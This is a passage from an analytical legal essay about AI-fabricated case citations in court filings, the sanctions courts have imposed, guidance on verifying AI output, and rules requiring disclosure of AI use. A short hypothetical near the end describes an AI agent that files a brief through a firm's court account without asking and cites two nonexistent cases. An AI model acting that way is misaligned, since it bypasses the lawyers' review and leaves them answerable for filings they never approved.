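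In nearly every one of these cases, the judge criticised the lawyer most harshly for what they did after someone had pointed out the fake. Forey's reply to the council, the "placeholder" in *Tajudin*, Panichi's insistence that three of his cases existed and Hersh's answers to the Fifth Circuit all made matters worse. A letter from the other side naming five cases that do not exist is far better proof of notice than any general warning from a regulator. Once a lawyer has received such a letter, it hardly matters whether they had also read the guidance.

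Rodriguez (2026), in *Harboring No Hallucinations*, disagrees that the rules are adequate. He reviewed federal decisions applying Rule 11 to lawyers who had relied on AI fabrications and found that judges treated similar conduct inconsistently. Some declined to sanction lawyers who had cited fakes unwittingly, while others held that good intentions were no defence. Individual fines ranged from $250 to $7,500. He argues that penalties this small do not deter lawyers who save time and money by skipping the checks. He also cites Jessica Gunder, who argued in 2024 that Rule 11 was poorly suited to the problem because of its procedural hurdles and its 21-day period for withdrawing a filing. Rodriguez would amend the rule so that courts acting on their own initiative no longer have to find bad faith, the 21-day period does not protect hallucinated authorities, and judges have more freedom to compensate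 the other side. He also wants a clearer statement of what a reasonable inquiry into AI output involves.

Elrod and Rodriguez are partly answering different questions. A rule can allow courts to punish a lawyer without deterring others, and Elrod wrote that the problem was getting worse. Rodriguez's evidence on deterrence is also weaker than his evidence on inconsistency. He cites a 2025 survey in which 54% of American lawyers in private firms reported using generative AI at work. With so many lawyers adopting a tool that makes mistakes, cases will rise even if sanctions deter some of them.

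His request for a clearer standard of inquiry is a bigger problem for Elrod's position. If "reasonable inquiry" needs clarification, the existing rules leave something open, and until somebody amends them judges will have to find the details elsewhere. The cases so far have not tested this, because the lawyers either checked nothing or could not show that they had checked. Elrod is right about those cases, and the guidance changed none of their outcomes. Her argument is weaker for a lawyer who checked imperfectly, for example by confirming that every case exists without reading the quotations, or by sampling one citation in five. The existing rules require such a lawyer to be reasonable but don't define which checks are enough, and a published list of steps would be an obvious place for a judge to look.

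### Borrowing between courts

Courts in different countries are quoting one another. The courts in *In re Baby Boy* and *Cassata* quoted at length Castel's account in *Mata* of the harms that fake opinions cause, from the opponent's wasted time to cynicism about the courts. Elrod drew on *ByoPlanet*, a 2025 decision by a federal court in Florida, to explain what ethical use of AI requires, and the assistant registrar in *Tajudin* used it to explain why blind reliance on AI is unreasonable. The assistant registrar also followed an Australian court in leaving out the name of the fake case, so that nobody would copy it from the judgment.

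Courts abroad have drawn on *Ayinde* the most. *Tajudin* took from it two of the factors for judging how serious the conduct was: the promptness and honesty of the lawyer's explanation, and the effect on the litigation. In September 2025 an Australian family court quoted Sharp's passage about the duties of heads of chambers and managing partners in *Helmold v Mariya (No 2)*. Six months later the Singapore High Court reproduced that quotation in *Tan Hai Peng*, and Mohan ended his judgment by adapting Sharp's words to cover every lawyer at the Singapore bar, "whenever and wherever they were qualified to do so".

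Guidance can cross borders in the same way. In July 2025, in a native title case called *Murray v Victoria*, a judge of Australia's Federal Court quoted the Chief Justice's notice on responsible use of AI. Mohan then quoted that judge in his Singapore judgment, but only to emphasize how seriously other courts take the problem. His order would be the same without the quotation.

Penalties and legal tests do not transfer so easily. Mohan declined to treat even the S$800 in *Tajudin* as a benchmark and held that courts have no tariff for such cases. The assistant registrar acknowledged that the foreign decisions in *Tajudin* did not set out factors for the question before the court, though they shed light on the relevant principles.

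Courts' borrowing from one another matters more in England and Singapore than elsewhere, because impropriety there can turn on the *Ridehalgh* consensus of professional and judicial opinion. Each new quotation makes that consensus look broader, even when the courts are all repeating *Mata* and *Ayinde*. This does no harm for fabricated citations, which no one defends, but it would be more of a problem on a disputed point. For example, Singapore's rule against using one AI tool to check another dates from 2024. If courts elsewhere keep quoting it, judges may treat the question as settled even when a lawyer relies on a much better checking tool.

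## The duty to check what AI produces

The duty to verify is a lawyer's duty to check AI output against reliable sources before relying on it. No court or bar association discussed here disputes it. It has moved further toward a binding standard than any other part of the guidance, partly because lawyers were always supposed to read the cases they cited. Guidance can still specify which features of a citation to check, in which sources, how thoroughly, and which lawyers on a case must do it. Much of the guidance is vague on these points, and the published documents disagree about how thorough the check must be.

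### Four versions of the duty

ABA Formal Opinion 512 bases the duty mainly on the conduct rule on competence. Under the opinion, a lawyer who relies on AI output without an appropriate degree of independent checking may breach that rule, and the appropriate degree depends on the tool and the task. The opinion separately says that before filing anything in court, lawyers must review AI output, including its legal analysis and citations, and correct the errors.

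The Texas Professional Ethics Committee's *Opinion 705*, issued in 2025, tells lawyers to "always verify the accuracy" of what generative AI gives them. The committee wrote that this should go without saying but apparently needs to be said, given the growing number of lawyers caught filing invented cases. It compared relying on AI to relying on an inexperienced or overconfident nonlawyer assistant, and held lawyers responsible for their work regardless of who "(or what)" wrote the first draft. Besides weeding out false results, lawyers must make sure that the content supports the client's interests.

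In the English case *Ayinde*, Sharp quoted the Bar Council's *Considerations when using ChatGPT and generative artificial intelligence software* (2024). The Bar Council revised the document in November 2025 and put the advice on checking under the heading "Mandatory verification of outputs and human oversight". Barristers must make sure that the authorities an AI tool cites exist, that the citations are accurate and that the cases support the point. A notice at the end still warns that the document is not "guidance" as the regulator's handbook uses the term and does not bind the regulator. But the Bar Council now writes at the top that its warnings reflect "current professional expectations", particularly after recent High Court judgments, and it quotes Sharp at length. Anyone trying to prove the professional consensus that matters under *Ridehalgh* can cite both the judgment and the Bar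 Council's document, but the two are not fully independent, because each relies on the other.

The Washington State Bar Association's *Advisory Opinion 202505* (2025) relies heavily on invented examples. In one, a junior associate accepts a new AI tool's research without checking whether the cases are accurate or relevant, and uses the tool to draft an important motion. The committee treated this as a problem of both competence and diligence, and wrote that the lawyer, not the tool, is ultimately responsible for the work. It did not break the checking down into steps. Washington State Bar News' *What Washington Attorneys Need to Know Now* (2026) criticizes the conduct rules behind the opinion for not stating exactly what verification requires.

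### What to check, and in which sources

A citation can go wrong in at least four ways. The case may not exist, the quotation may not be in it, the court may have decided something other than what is claimed, or a later court may have overruled it. Judges have been more explicit about these problems than the ethics committees have.

In the Minnesota case *Nuvola v. Wright*, Judge Laurie Miller described several checks that lawyers should make when they use AI to draft filings. Her decision, the Hennepin County District Court's *Order on Rule 11 Sanctions and Referral to Lawyers Professional Responsibility Board* (2025), concerned Frederic Knaak, a lawyer with decades of practice who had used AI to draft a motion to send a dispute to arbitration. He told the court that he had researched real cases himself, given them to the program and expected it to cite them. It cited nonexistent cases,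 and he filed the brief without checking it. Miller wrote that lawyers must at a minimum remove all nonexistent cases, and should also make sure that their citations are accurate and do not misstate the facts or holdings. She identified the breach as his failure to check that the citations were "good law", a term lawyers normally use for cases that are still in force.

She pointed to Westlaw and LexisNexis, commercial databases that offered citation checks long before generative AI. She had found the fakes by looking up the key cases and reading them. She also mentioned Quick Check, a Westlaw feature that lists the authorities in an uploaded brief. She did not endorse it as a substitute for traditional checking, but she reasoned that its existence shows how quickly a lawyer can make the inquiry that Rule 11 demands. This matters to the argument because skipping a check is less reasonable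 when the check is quick.

Miller fined Knaak $1,000, referred him to the state's disciplinary office and ordered him to give five talks on the dangers of AI to lawyers or law students. Her only reference to AI guidance is a footnote citing a bar journal article to show that he would easily find an audience for the talks, and the order would be the same without it.

*Noland v. Land of the Free, L.P.*, a California Court of Appeal decision from two months earlier, sets a stricter test. The judges wrote that no court paper should contain any citation that the responsible lawyer has not "personally read and verified", whether it came from AI or anywhere else, and they called reading one's authorities a fundamental duty. In the opening brief, 21 of the 23 quotations from cases were invented, though most were attributed to real cases. The lawyer, Amir Mostafavi, said he had not known that AI could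 invent cases. He also argued that his legal points were sound because cases he had not cited supported them. The judges rejected both arguments, fined him $10,000, which they called conservative in view of his remorse, and directed the clerk to send the opinion to the State Bar.

The sources a lawyer can use to check citations depend partly on money. Sharp noted in *Ayinde* that barristers can always use their Inn's library. Canada has CanLII, a free database with generally complete coverage of judgments since 2001, and a Canadian tribunal remarked that checking whether a case exists takes only a search there. American lawyers mostly have to pay. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) point out in *Who Checks the Citations?* that the federal courts' document system charges by the page, while CourtListener, a large free collection run by a nonprofit, is incomplete and does not show whether a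 case is still good law. A lawyer without a subscription can therefore confirm many citations for free but will find it much harder to check whether those cases have been overruled.

### Opinion 512's sliding scale

In Opinion 512, the ABA committee said that the amount of checking varies and gave reasons for doing less. Lawyers may need to do "less independent verification or review" when a tool was built for legal practice or handles one narrow legal job, such as brainstorming, and especially when their own past use of it gives them good reason to rely on it. In the committee's example, a lawyer who needs summaries of many long contracts may not have to read them all if the lawyer has first compared the tool's summaries of a smaller set with the documents and found them accurate.

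The National Law Review's *American Bar Association and Mississippi Bar Are Giving Lawyers Flawed AI Guidance* (2026) criticises this passage and Mississippi's ethics opinion, which copies it word for word and adds the advice to "trust but verify". It argues that a lawyer who has used a legal research tool for months without noticing a fake case would read the passage as permission to check less, and would then file a fake case. The ABA committee described AI tools as a rapidly moving target, so a lawyer's experience from last month may be with a different model. The committee also cited the 2024 evaluation, which found that even specialised legal research tools hallucinate.

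Some arithmetic strengthens this criticism. Suppose a tool invents one citation in fifty, and a lawyer checks the first fifty it gives her. If the errors are independent, there is a 36% chance that all fifty are real, and she may then conclude that the tool is reliable. If she goes on to file a brief with thirty unchecked citations, there is a 45% chance that at least one is fake. She would need to check about 150 citations and find them all real to be 95% confident that the tool's error rate was below one in fifty. Her experience with the tool also counts as evidence only if she checked its output at the time, because she would not otherwise have found the fake cases.

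The ABA committee has good reasons for its position, though. If lawyers had to repeat by hand everything a tool did, there would be little point in using it. Testing a sample is a reasonable way to control quality when reading every document is impractical, and lawyers check the work of human reviewers the same way. Output used only for ideas needs little checking because the lawyer isn't yet asserting anything to anyone. The passage on court documents also doesn't allow less checking for familiar tools, so lawyers will find it hard to defend a fake citation by quoting the passage about experience.

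The critic, like the ABA committee, would let the amount of checking vary. Lawyers would verify "according to risk", and for a first pass could rely on testing a subset of contracts if the test is recent and fits the matter. The two disagree about what may reduce the checking. The committee let the lawyer's confidence in the tool count, while the critic would look mainly at the harm an error could do. For citations the critic seems right, since looking up a case takes minutes and an invented one can lead to a fine or a referral. The committee's approach is more practical for a first sort of ten thousand contracts, though the committee would have done better to always require a measured sample, as the contract example does, and to drop the looser reference to experience.

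Other bar associations have not all followed the ABA. The Bar Council accepts that specialised legal tools err less often, but it holds their users equally responsible and considers it essential to verify the authorities those tools cite. The Washington State Bar Association gives the example of Lola, a fictional lawyer who has become complacent about checking because her firm's tool did well in past cases. The example appears under the duty to communicate with clients, so it is not a ruling on how much checking she owed, but the association's committee plainly did not intend her as a model.

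### Who has to check

The duty to check a filing falls most obviously on the lawyer who signs it, and not having read it is no defence. LawFuel's *The Partner Who Signed the Brief* describes how Kelly Rankin, a federal judge in Wyoming, sanctioned three lawyers in February 2025 over a motion that cited nine cases, eight of which did not exist. Rudwin Ayala, of the large injury firm Morgan & Morgan, had used the firm's in-house AI tool. Rankin fined him $3,000 and withdrew his permission to appear in the case as an out-of-state lawyer. Rankin found that T. Michael Morgan, who was supervising Ayala, and Taly Goody, the local lawyer, had signed the motion without reading it, and fined them $1,000 each.

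The supervising partner's duty also rests on the conduct rules, which make lawyers responsible for supervising colleagues and other staff. Washington's example is Anne, a senior partner who introduces an AI research tool with one short email, leaves the training to its users, and gives a rushed motion "a cursory glance" before filing it. The committee criticised her review of the motion and her earlier failure to provide training or a clear policy requiring humans to check the output.

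A firm's written policy does not guarantee that its lawyers will check what AI produces. Minnesota Lawyer (2026) reports on a New York appeal in which a lawyer named Sanders admitted that he had negligently failed to verify AI-assisted research, although his firm's policy required lawyers to review and confirm such work personally. The policy was private and bound only the firm's own lawyers, but it made his failure easy to describe. The firm's general counsel also gave evidence to the court. A strict policy gives a firm a little protection, but a lawyer who ignores it has less to say in their own defense.

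American courts often require an out-of-state lawyer to work with local counsel, a locally admitted lawyer who may contribute little beyond a signature and knowledge of local procedure. Rankin's order treats that signature as a promise that the local lawyer has made her own inquiry, and the text of Rule 11 supports that reading. But courts need not fine every local lawyer, and a Delaware order of November 2026 did not fine local counsel.

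Lawyers are also beginning to bear some responsibility for checking their opponents' filings. In *Noland* the defendants won the appeal and asked for their legal fees as a sanction. The judges refused because the defendants' lawyers had not alerted the court to the fake citations and seem to have learned of them only from the court's order. LawSites' *A New Wrinkle in AI Hallucination Cases* (2025) called it perhaps the first decision to touch on a duty to detect an opponent's fake citations. Bloomberg Government's *Detecting AI Misconduct by Opposing Counsel Is a Lawyer's Duty* goes further, asserting the duty in its title.

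That reads too much into the decision. The judges also noted that the defendants had filed no statement of their fees, which might have been reason enough to refuse them, and they still awarded the ordinary costs of the appeal. The defendants' lawyers missed a chance to recover money, but nobody found that they had breached a duty. It would be odd to pay lawyers for dealing with fakes they had not noticed. When opponents spend time on bad citations, courts can compensate them. NWSidebar's *Parade of Horribles* (2026) describes an Oregon federal case in which the defendants recovered their fees for both the summary judgment and the sanctions briefing.

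*Nuvola* is better evidence for a duty. The plaintiff's lawyer, John Braun, had not looked up the cases in Knaak's brief because he thought he had the winning argument. Miller found this troubling because it left only the judge to catch fake citations. She did not sanction him, but she reminded both sides that responding to an opponent's argument includes "a basic cite-check". For now the duty carries no penalty in court, though a client who lost a point to a fake case might hold the lawyer responsible.

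### Errors that a quick check misses

A lawyer who finds a cited case in a database has ruled out only the crudest error, citing a case that doesn't exist. Mostafavi's brief in *Noland* attributed a passage about repeated summary judgment motions to *Schimmel v. Levin*, a real case that does not mention summary judgment. Most of his fake quotations were likewise attributed to real cases, so checking only that the cases existed would have missed them. The $10,000 fine shows that California lawyers must also check what the cases say.

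The line between misdescribing a case and advocating for a client is less clear. Lawyers have always interpreted helpful cases generously, and judges normally respond by disagreeing. The duty to read the case is easier to apply, and a lawyer who has read it and argues for a stretched interpretation has at least done what *Noland* requires, though other rules still forbid her to misstate the case knowingly. If she took the same interpretation from an AI summary and never opened the case, she has breached the duty to verify, even if a judge might have found the interpretation tolerable. The two briefs could be identical, so courts will usually discover the breach only when the result is bad enough for them to ask how she prepared it.

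The standard is harder to apply when the error comes from a paid legal database's own AI, because a subscriber may reasonably assume that a company which publishes the law reports will not misreport them. But the AI feature writes new text about the judgments in the database, and a lawyer can rely on a stored judgment without relying on the AI's description of it. Demir cites a federal matter from October 2026 in which the person who wrote the filings admitted relying on statements of law from Westlaw's AI without checking them. In such a case the ABA's sentence about legal tools offers the lawyer some help, but the Bar Council's advice offers none. Checking is also unusually easy, because the judgment is normally available in the same subscription, and a court seems unlikely to accept that a lawyer couldn't reasonably have opened it.

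### Checking one AI tool with another

Mostafavi's experience supports Singapore's rule against checking one AI tool with another. Mixon, a managing attorney at the court that decided the case, reports in *Four AIs, 21 fabrications, one $10,000 sanction* that Mostafavi used ChatGPT to improve his brief and then ran it through Claude, Gemini and Grok, but the fabrications remained. Mixon concludes that AI cannot verify AI. The *Noland* judges adopted a Florida court's statement that lawyers cannot delegate checking to AI or "any other form of technology". Taken literally, this would rule out even the database tools that Miller mentioned with some approval.

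Liu and colleagues tested the question more systematically, using 1,300 short texts. Of these, 1,000 were excerpts from federal appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before lawyers had chatbots. The researchers planted five kinds of error in half of the excerpts: nonexistent citations, case names that did not match the citation, wrong page references, quotations with a word or two changed, and misstated holdings. The other 300 texts were statements of holdings that language models had written in an earlier study. The researchers checked these by hand and found that only 42 were right.

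They then asked several models to find the errors in 390 of the texts. Some versions worked as agents, which could search a legal database and the web in several steps before answering. Recall is the share of errors a system found, and precision is the share of its warnings that were correct.

| System | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 as an agent | 84.4% | 40.8% |
| GPT-5 without search tools | 58.2% | 36.9% |
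| Gemini 2.5 Flash as an agent | 66.9% | 16.9% |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | 62.8% | 76.1% |

A lawyer using the GPT-5 agent would miss about one error in six, and about three in five warnings would be false. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent software, gave mostly correct warnings but missed more than a third of the errors. Almost every model found over 80% of the nonexistent cases and mismatched names when it could search. GPT-5 also caught 95.2% of the altered quotations and 83.2% of the misstated holdings, but only 52.8% of the wrong page references, partly because free copies of judgments often lack the official page numbers.

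Many of the false alarms involved genuine citations that a CourtListener lookup did not return. The test included 132 of these. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9% of them as fake, while GPT-5 more often searched other sources and flagged 25%. Absence from a free database is weak evidence that a case is invented, and an opponent who accused a lawyer on that basis would risk making a false accusation.

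These figures probably understate what a lawyer could do now, since GPT-5 dates from August 2025 and much stronger models are available. But they may overstate the tools' performance in other ways. Real briefs are far longer than the excerpts (the longest that Liu and colleagues collected had over 1,000 citations). Real errors are also rarer than planted ones, so a larger share of warnings would be false. The five error types don't include citations to overruled cases.

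The experiment is still evidence against the blanket claim that AI cannot verify AI. Access to the judgments raised GPT-5's recall by 26 points, so a chatbot that has to answer from memory is a much worse checker than the same model with a search tool. The GPT-5 agent also found more than ten citation errors that human lawyers had made in the original briefs. Demir's experiment with missing holdings supports the same conclusion. He paired the best generative model with a decision model, which returns a probability for each option instead of writing text. Accepting an answer only when the two agreed halved the wrong citations but sent more questions to a person.

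On this evidence, a lawyer who runs a good checker over a draft and then reads the cases is more careful than one who only reads the cases. Relying on the checker alone would fail *Noland*'s test, which looks justified given these error rates.

### An agent that files on its own

Every version of the duty assumes that a person has time to check what the software writes before anyone relies on it. Agents can remove that time. Suppose a firm gives an agent access to its court filing account and asks it to draft a reply brief due that night. The agent files the brief without asking, and two of the cases it cites are fake. None of the lawyers in the orders discussed here faced this situation.

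In an American federal court, a filing counts as signed by a lawyer if it is made through the lawyer's account, carries the lawyer's name and has the lawyer's authorisation. If an AI tool files a brief through that account, the lawyer could argue that he authorised only a draft, so he never signed the brief or certified anything under Rule 11. A judge might answer that giving the tool access to the account was authorisation enough. Even if the lawyer did not sign the brief, he certifies it if he later argues from it. If he instead withdraws it as soon as he discovers it, he has a respectable defence against a sanction.

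He would have a much weaker defence on competence and supervision, because those duties do not depend on a signature. The Washington committee deliberately defined AI to include agents and future systems that work with substantial independence, and it expects lawyers to understand a tool before using it. A lawyer who did not know that the agent could file has not met that expectation. If he did know, he could have prevented the problem by keeping the filing password from the software, a precaution he has to take before there is any output to check.

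## Requirements to disclose or certify AI use

A disclosure rule requires people to tell the court that they used AI in a filing, or to certify that somebody checked its output. Most guidance on checking began as advice and slowly gained whatever force it has, but American judges began making disclosure compulsory in mid-2023, more than a year before the American Bar Association published Opinion 512. Courts have disagreed about these rules from the start.

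The rules take four forms:

- A declaration of use tells the court that AI helped to write a document, and sometimes which tool wrote which passages.
- A checking certificate is a signed statement that a person has verified whatever the AI produced.
- Disclosure on request lets lawyers keep quiet about AI unless a judge asks.
- A ban keeps AI out of certain documents altogether.

Many orders require both a declaration of AI use, which informs the judge how a document was written, and a certificate of checking, which is a promise about the document's accuracy. An objection to one requirement often does not apply to the other.

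### American standing orders

A federal judge can set requirements for her own cases by issuing a standing order, which binds everyone who appears before her. Brantley Starr, a federal judge in Dallas, issued one about a week after the truth came out in *Mata*. It was apparently the first on generative AI in court filings, according to Hunton's *Will Mandatory Generative AI Use Certifications Become The Norm In Legal Filings?* The order, reproduced in the Volokh Conspiracy's *Federal Judge Requires All Lawyers to File Certificates*, required lawyers and people representing themselves to file a single certificate at the start of the case. They had to certify either that generative AI had drafted no part of the filing or that a human being had checked any language it drafted against print reporters or traditional legal databases.

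Starr's order required lawyers to address the checking of AI output, but not to disclose whether they used AI. In the form for his cases, the Northern District of Texas' *Certificate Regarding Judge-Specific Requirements* (2024), lawyers certify in one sentence that generative AI will not draft any part of a filing "or" that a person will check any language it drafts. A lawyer who used ChatGPT every day could sign the same words as one who had never opened it, and Starr would not learn which of them had used it. The original order also gave ChatGPT, Harvey.AI and Google Bard as examples, and Google renamed Bard within a year.

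Judges in Illinois took different approaches to AI use between July 2023 and April 2024, according to a tracker by the law firm Ropes & Gray. Judge Jeffrey Cole required lawyers to disclose any AI tool used for research or drafting, while Judge Iain Johnston only reminded them that Rule 11 applied. In the Cook County state court, one judge wanted a notice in the caption of any filing prepared with a large language model. Another, Judge Cleary, required disclosure of any AI used in creating a filing, with no exception for legal research software. A lawyer who ran an ordinary search in a database with AI features therefore arguably had to disclose it.

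Gabriel Fuentes, a magistrate judge in Chicago, at first required lawyers to disclose which AI tools they had used and how. By April 2024 he had dropped both requirements and added that he did not mean to discourage AI use or give extra scrutiny to briefs that disclosed it. According to Law360's *Tracking Federal Judge Orders On Artificial Intelligence*, he later told an American Bar Association panel that he had pulled the order back because it was slightly burdensome and no longer necessary.

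Sharon Johnson Coleman, a district judge in the same courthouse, banned the use of any AI to draft memoranda of law. In *Shanmugavelandy v. AbbVie* (2025), a plaintiff without a lawyer admitted at a hearing that he had used AI to draft his pleadings. Coleman appreciated his openness but took the AI use into account when she dismissed his case. Three months later he filed a motion citing cases that contradicted his own claims, and she presumed from this that he was still using AI. She may well have been right, but people also misread cases without AI, and a judge who has banned it has little to go on except the quality of the work.

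Judges kept issuing AI disclosure orders after Fuentes's retreat. In May 2025 José Arteaga, a magistrate judge in Philadelphia, ordered filers to identify the AI-generated portions, the tool and how they had used it, and to certify every citation. Law360's *Judges' AI Orders Keep Trickling In As Fake Citations Persist* reports other new orders from the same year. More followed in 2026, with heavier consequences. An April order from the Middle District of Florida (2026) lets the judge strike a filing that lacks the required certification without reading its substance or letting the party amend it. Davis (2026), a magistrate judge in the Eastern District of Texas, will assume that any filing without a certificate was prepared without AI, so a lawyer who used AI and forgets the certificate has in effect told the court something false. Gonzalez (2026), a federal judge in the Western District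 of Texas, requires lawyers to certify that their use of AI has not exposed confidential or privileged information, which an opponent could not check from the filing.

### The Fifth Circuit's rejected rule

The Fifth Circuit, which oversees all three of those Texas courts, had considered requiring a certificate of its own and rejected the idea. After *Mata*, the court appointed three judges to study AI. They drafted a rule, almost identical to Starr's requirement, under which lawyers and people representing themselves would certify either that they had not used generative AI to prepare a document or that a human had checked the AI-generated text for accuracy.

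Judges, professors and practitioners submitted thirteen comments on the proposed rule. Many commenters argued that it was unnecessary because Rule 11 and its appellate counterpart already require lawyers to submit accurate information. The three judges recommended dropping the rule, the full court agreed, and the court posted a notice on its website reminding lawyers to review their filings. This account comes from Elrod in *Fletcher*, who does not say how many comments were for or against the rule. Her dates also conflict, because she says the court appointed the three judges in spring 2024, but the notice proposing their rule is dated 4 January 2024.

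The rule the court rejected would probably not have prevented the false quotations in *Fletcher*, since a lawyer as careless as Heather Hersh would probably have signed the certificate anyway. But a false certificate would have been useful evidence, sparing the judges most of the work of establishing that she had used AI.

The Fifth Circuit's choice applied only to filings in that court. The Northern District of Texas had a district-wide disclosure rule by September 2024, and Davis and Gonzalez issued their orders within about four months of *Fletcher*. A lawyer may therefore have to certify a brief in a trial court within the circuit, then make the same arguments on appeal without mentioning AI.

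### Canada and Australia

The Federal Court of Canada issued a notice in December 2023 requiring a declaration of AI use. Under the version revised in May 2024, if AI created or generated any content in a document, the first paragraph must disclose this. The court said that a declaration alone would not count against anyone.

The court has enforced the notice. In *Hussein v. Canada* (2025), an immigration lawyer cited nonexistent cases and disclosed that he had relied on Visto.ai, a research tool for immigration practitioners, only after several directions from the court. The judge called generative AI a perfectly valid tool but held that lawyers must declare its use and a human must verify its output. The judge also ordered the lawyer to pay $100 personally. In *Lloyd's Register Canada v. Choi* (2025), the court removed from its file the motion record of a self-represented man who had also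 cited invented cases without a declaration. Because both filings contained fabricated cases, neither decision settles what would happen to an accurate brief filed without a required AI declaration.

The New South Wales Supreme Court's practice note on generative AI, SC Gen 23, took effect in early 2025. *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents*, the Civil Justice Council's interim report on English procedure, summarises its main requirements. Affidavits and witness statements must not contain AI-generated content and must include a statement to that effect. Where a lawyer has used AI for written submissions, the author must verify in the submissions that every authority exists, is accurate and is relevant to the proceedings. In exceptional cases, a party may ask permission to use AI for an exhibit to a witness statement.

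Under the Chief Justice's notice of April 2025, parties in the Federal Court of Australia must disclose AI use if a judge or registrar asks them to. The judge in *Murray v Victoria*, a native title case, quoted the notice, but the case concerned false citations, not a failure to disclose. A Sydney barrister may therefore have to verify AI-assisted submissions in writing for the Supreme Court of New South Wales, but need not mention AI in the Federal Court unless asked.

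### England and Wales

Under the English judiciary's October 2025 guidance, a lawyer who uses AI responsibly ordinarily has no reason to mention it, though a judge may sometimes need to confirm that someone has checked the citations. In February 2026 a working group of the Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil procedure, asked whether the courts needed stricter requirements.

The group proposed different rules for documents from lawyers, witnesses and experts. Pleadings set out each side's case, and skeleton arguments summarise the legal submissions. Both come from lawyers, whose regulators can punish them, and the group proposed requiring no declaration for either, provided that the document named the lawyer taking professional responsibility for it. A trial witness statement is supposed to give the witness's evidence in the witness's own words, and the group proposed that the lawyer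 declare that AI had not generated the content, including by "altering, embellishing, strengthening, diluting or rephrasing" it. Experts would have to explain what AI they had used and name the tools.

The Bar Council replied in April. It agreed with the working group about pleadings and skeleton arguments, and saw no principled reason to make barristers disclose AI research when they don't have to disclose using Westlaw, which itself increasingly contains AI. If the courts did want a statement, it preferred one like New South Wales's, which certifies that the checking has been done. It went further than the working group on witness statements, wanting the same declaration on those prepared for earlier hearings, because AI can introduce words that aren't the witness's own there too.

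In its reply, the Bar Council pointed out that it had published AI guidance and that the barristers' regulator would very likely do the same, and continued, "The court should be able to assume that this guidance has been followed." But its guidance does not bind the regulator, so the Bar Council was asking the courts to do without a rule and rely on advice that barristers are formally free to ignore. A judge who agrees to rely on that advice will probably be hard on a barrister who ignored it.

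Other groups thought the proposal went either not far enough or too far. The Association of Costs Lawyers, in *All court documents should include declaration on use of AI*, urged a declaration on every document, whether from lawyers, litigants in person or unregulated costs draftspersons. Legal Futures' *Declarations on AI in witness statements "would reduce efficiency"* reports that personal injury lawyers thought even the witness statement proposal would cause satellite litigation, meaning side disputes about the declaration itself.

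The final report, published at the end of October 2026, made 15 recommendations. It contains no general duty on lawyers to declare AI use or name their tools, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Civil Justice Council calls for new practice direction on AI use*. The working group had suggested letting parties seek permission to use AI, but Carolino (2026), in *Report addresses AI use to prepare documents in UK civil proceedings*, reports that it decided against requiring them to apply. The report kept the declaration on witness statements but changed it. The person giving factual evidence would now declare that no AI tool had "generated or influenced" the statement's substantive content, according to Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use" to court* (2026). Experts would make a similar declaration, with enough detail for the other side to test their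 evidence.

None of this binds anyone until the committee that writes the civil procedure rules adopts it. The report recommends that the committee issue a practice direction consolidating the courts' approach to accuracy, verification and responsibility, and that the regulators explore joint guidance. The working group rejected a disclosure requirement for lawyers' documents but would put the duty to verify into a court text, which would make it considerably firmer than in the Bar Council's advice. Some judges may act before the committee does. *UK judge instructs expert witnesses to be transparent about AI use* (So, 2026) reported on 9 November that a judge had told experts to be open about AI, as the report recommends.

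### Does disclosure make lawyers more careful?

Supporters of disclosure can argue that a certificate makes lawyers stop and think just before they file. Critics usually object that signing the brief should already do this, yet lawyers still sign briefs they have not read, as two of the three lawyers in the Wyoming case did. Such lawyers will probably sign the certificate unread too.

There is little direct evidence on whether disclosure rules prevent AI hallucinations in court filings. Elrod lists eleven decisions about hallucinations in lawyers' filings from trial and bankruptcy courts in the Fifth Circuit's territory. One came from the Northern District of Texas in November 2025, more than a year after the date of that court's disclosure rule. The rule evidently does not prevent every case, but her list is only a set of examples and does not show whether the rule prevented some.

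Certificates may be more useful after the damage is done. A judge who raises sanctions on her own initiative may have to find bad faith, which Rodriguez considers too high a standard. A lawyer who certifies that a human checked the citations when no human did has made a false statement about his own conduct, and honest ignorance about chatbots is a weak defense. The certificate would achieve part of what Rodriguez wants without amending Rule 11.

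Requiring people to declare AI use can discourage honesty, a problem that a checking certificate avoids. Fuentes and the Canadian court both felt the need to promise that they would not think worse of people who declared. A declaration can also become a substitute for care. The Bar Council reported that some barristers worry an expert might mention the AI and feel that this had discharged the duty to confirm its conclusions independently.

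### Does it help judges decide what to check?

Labels on AI-assisted briefs could help a judge with limited time decide which to check first. How well this works depends on which lawyers apply the label. Suppose that a court receives 1,000 briefs, that lawyers wrote 400 of them with AI, and that 20 of those 400 contain a fabricated citation. If 30% of AI users declare their use, and careful and careless lawyers declare equally often, 6 of the 120 labelled briefs (5%) contain a fabricated citation, compared with 14 of the 880 unlabelled ones (1.6%). A labelled brief is then about three times as likely to contain one, but most of the briefs with fabricated citations are unlabelled.

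Now suppose that lawyers who file fabrications declare AI use only half as often as the rest, which seems realistic, since many are rushed or hiding something. The labelled pile shrinks to 117 briefs, 3 of them with fabrications. The fabrication rate is then 2.6% among labelled briefs and 1.9% among the others, and a judge who checked only the labelled pile would miss 17 of the 20 bad briefs. She would do better running every brief through a citation checker, since looking up whether a case exists is quick and doesn't rely on lawyers' honesty.

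A declaration of AI use is more useful for people without lawyers, who account for most of the fabrications and have no regulator. The Civil Justice Council accepted that a declaration might at least alert the court that their material could be wrong, though these litigants might ignore the requirement. Paperwork also burdens them most. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) notes that where a New York judge adopts the state's model rule on AI, litigants without lawyers have the same review and certification duties as attorneys. It also cites a study of 1,600 federal civil complaints in which the share of text that a detector flagged as AI-generated rose from about 1% in 2023 to about 18% in 2026. Detectors make mistakes, but a rise this large suggests that a declaration requirement would soon apply to a large share of cases.

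### Does the label still mean anything once most software contains AI?

The Civil Justice Council's working group doubted that a declaration of AI use would help judges. It expected that people would soon struggle to tell when AI had contributed to a document, because the makers of legal software keep adding AI to their products. Garfield Law, a firm in England, already uses AI to produce particulars of claim, overseen by human lawyers. Every pleading from Garfield would carry the declaration, and the judge would learn only that it came from Garfield. If 950 of the 1,000 briefs in the earlier example carried a label, the label would be useless for choosing which to read first.

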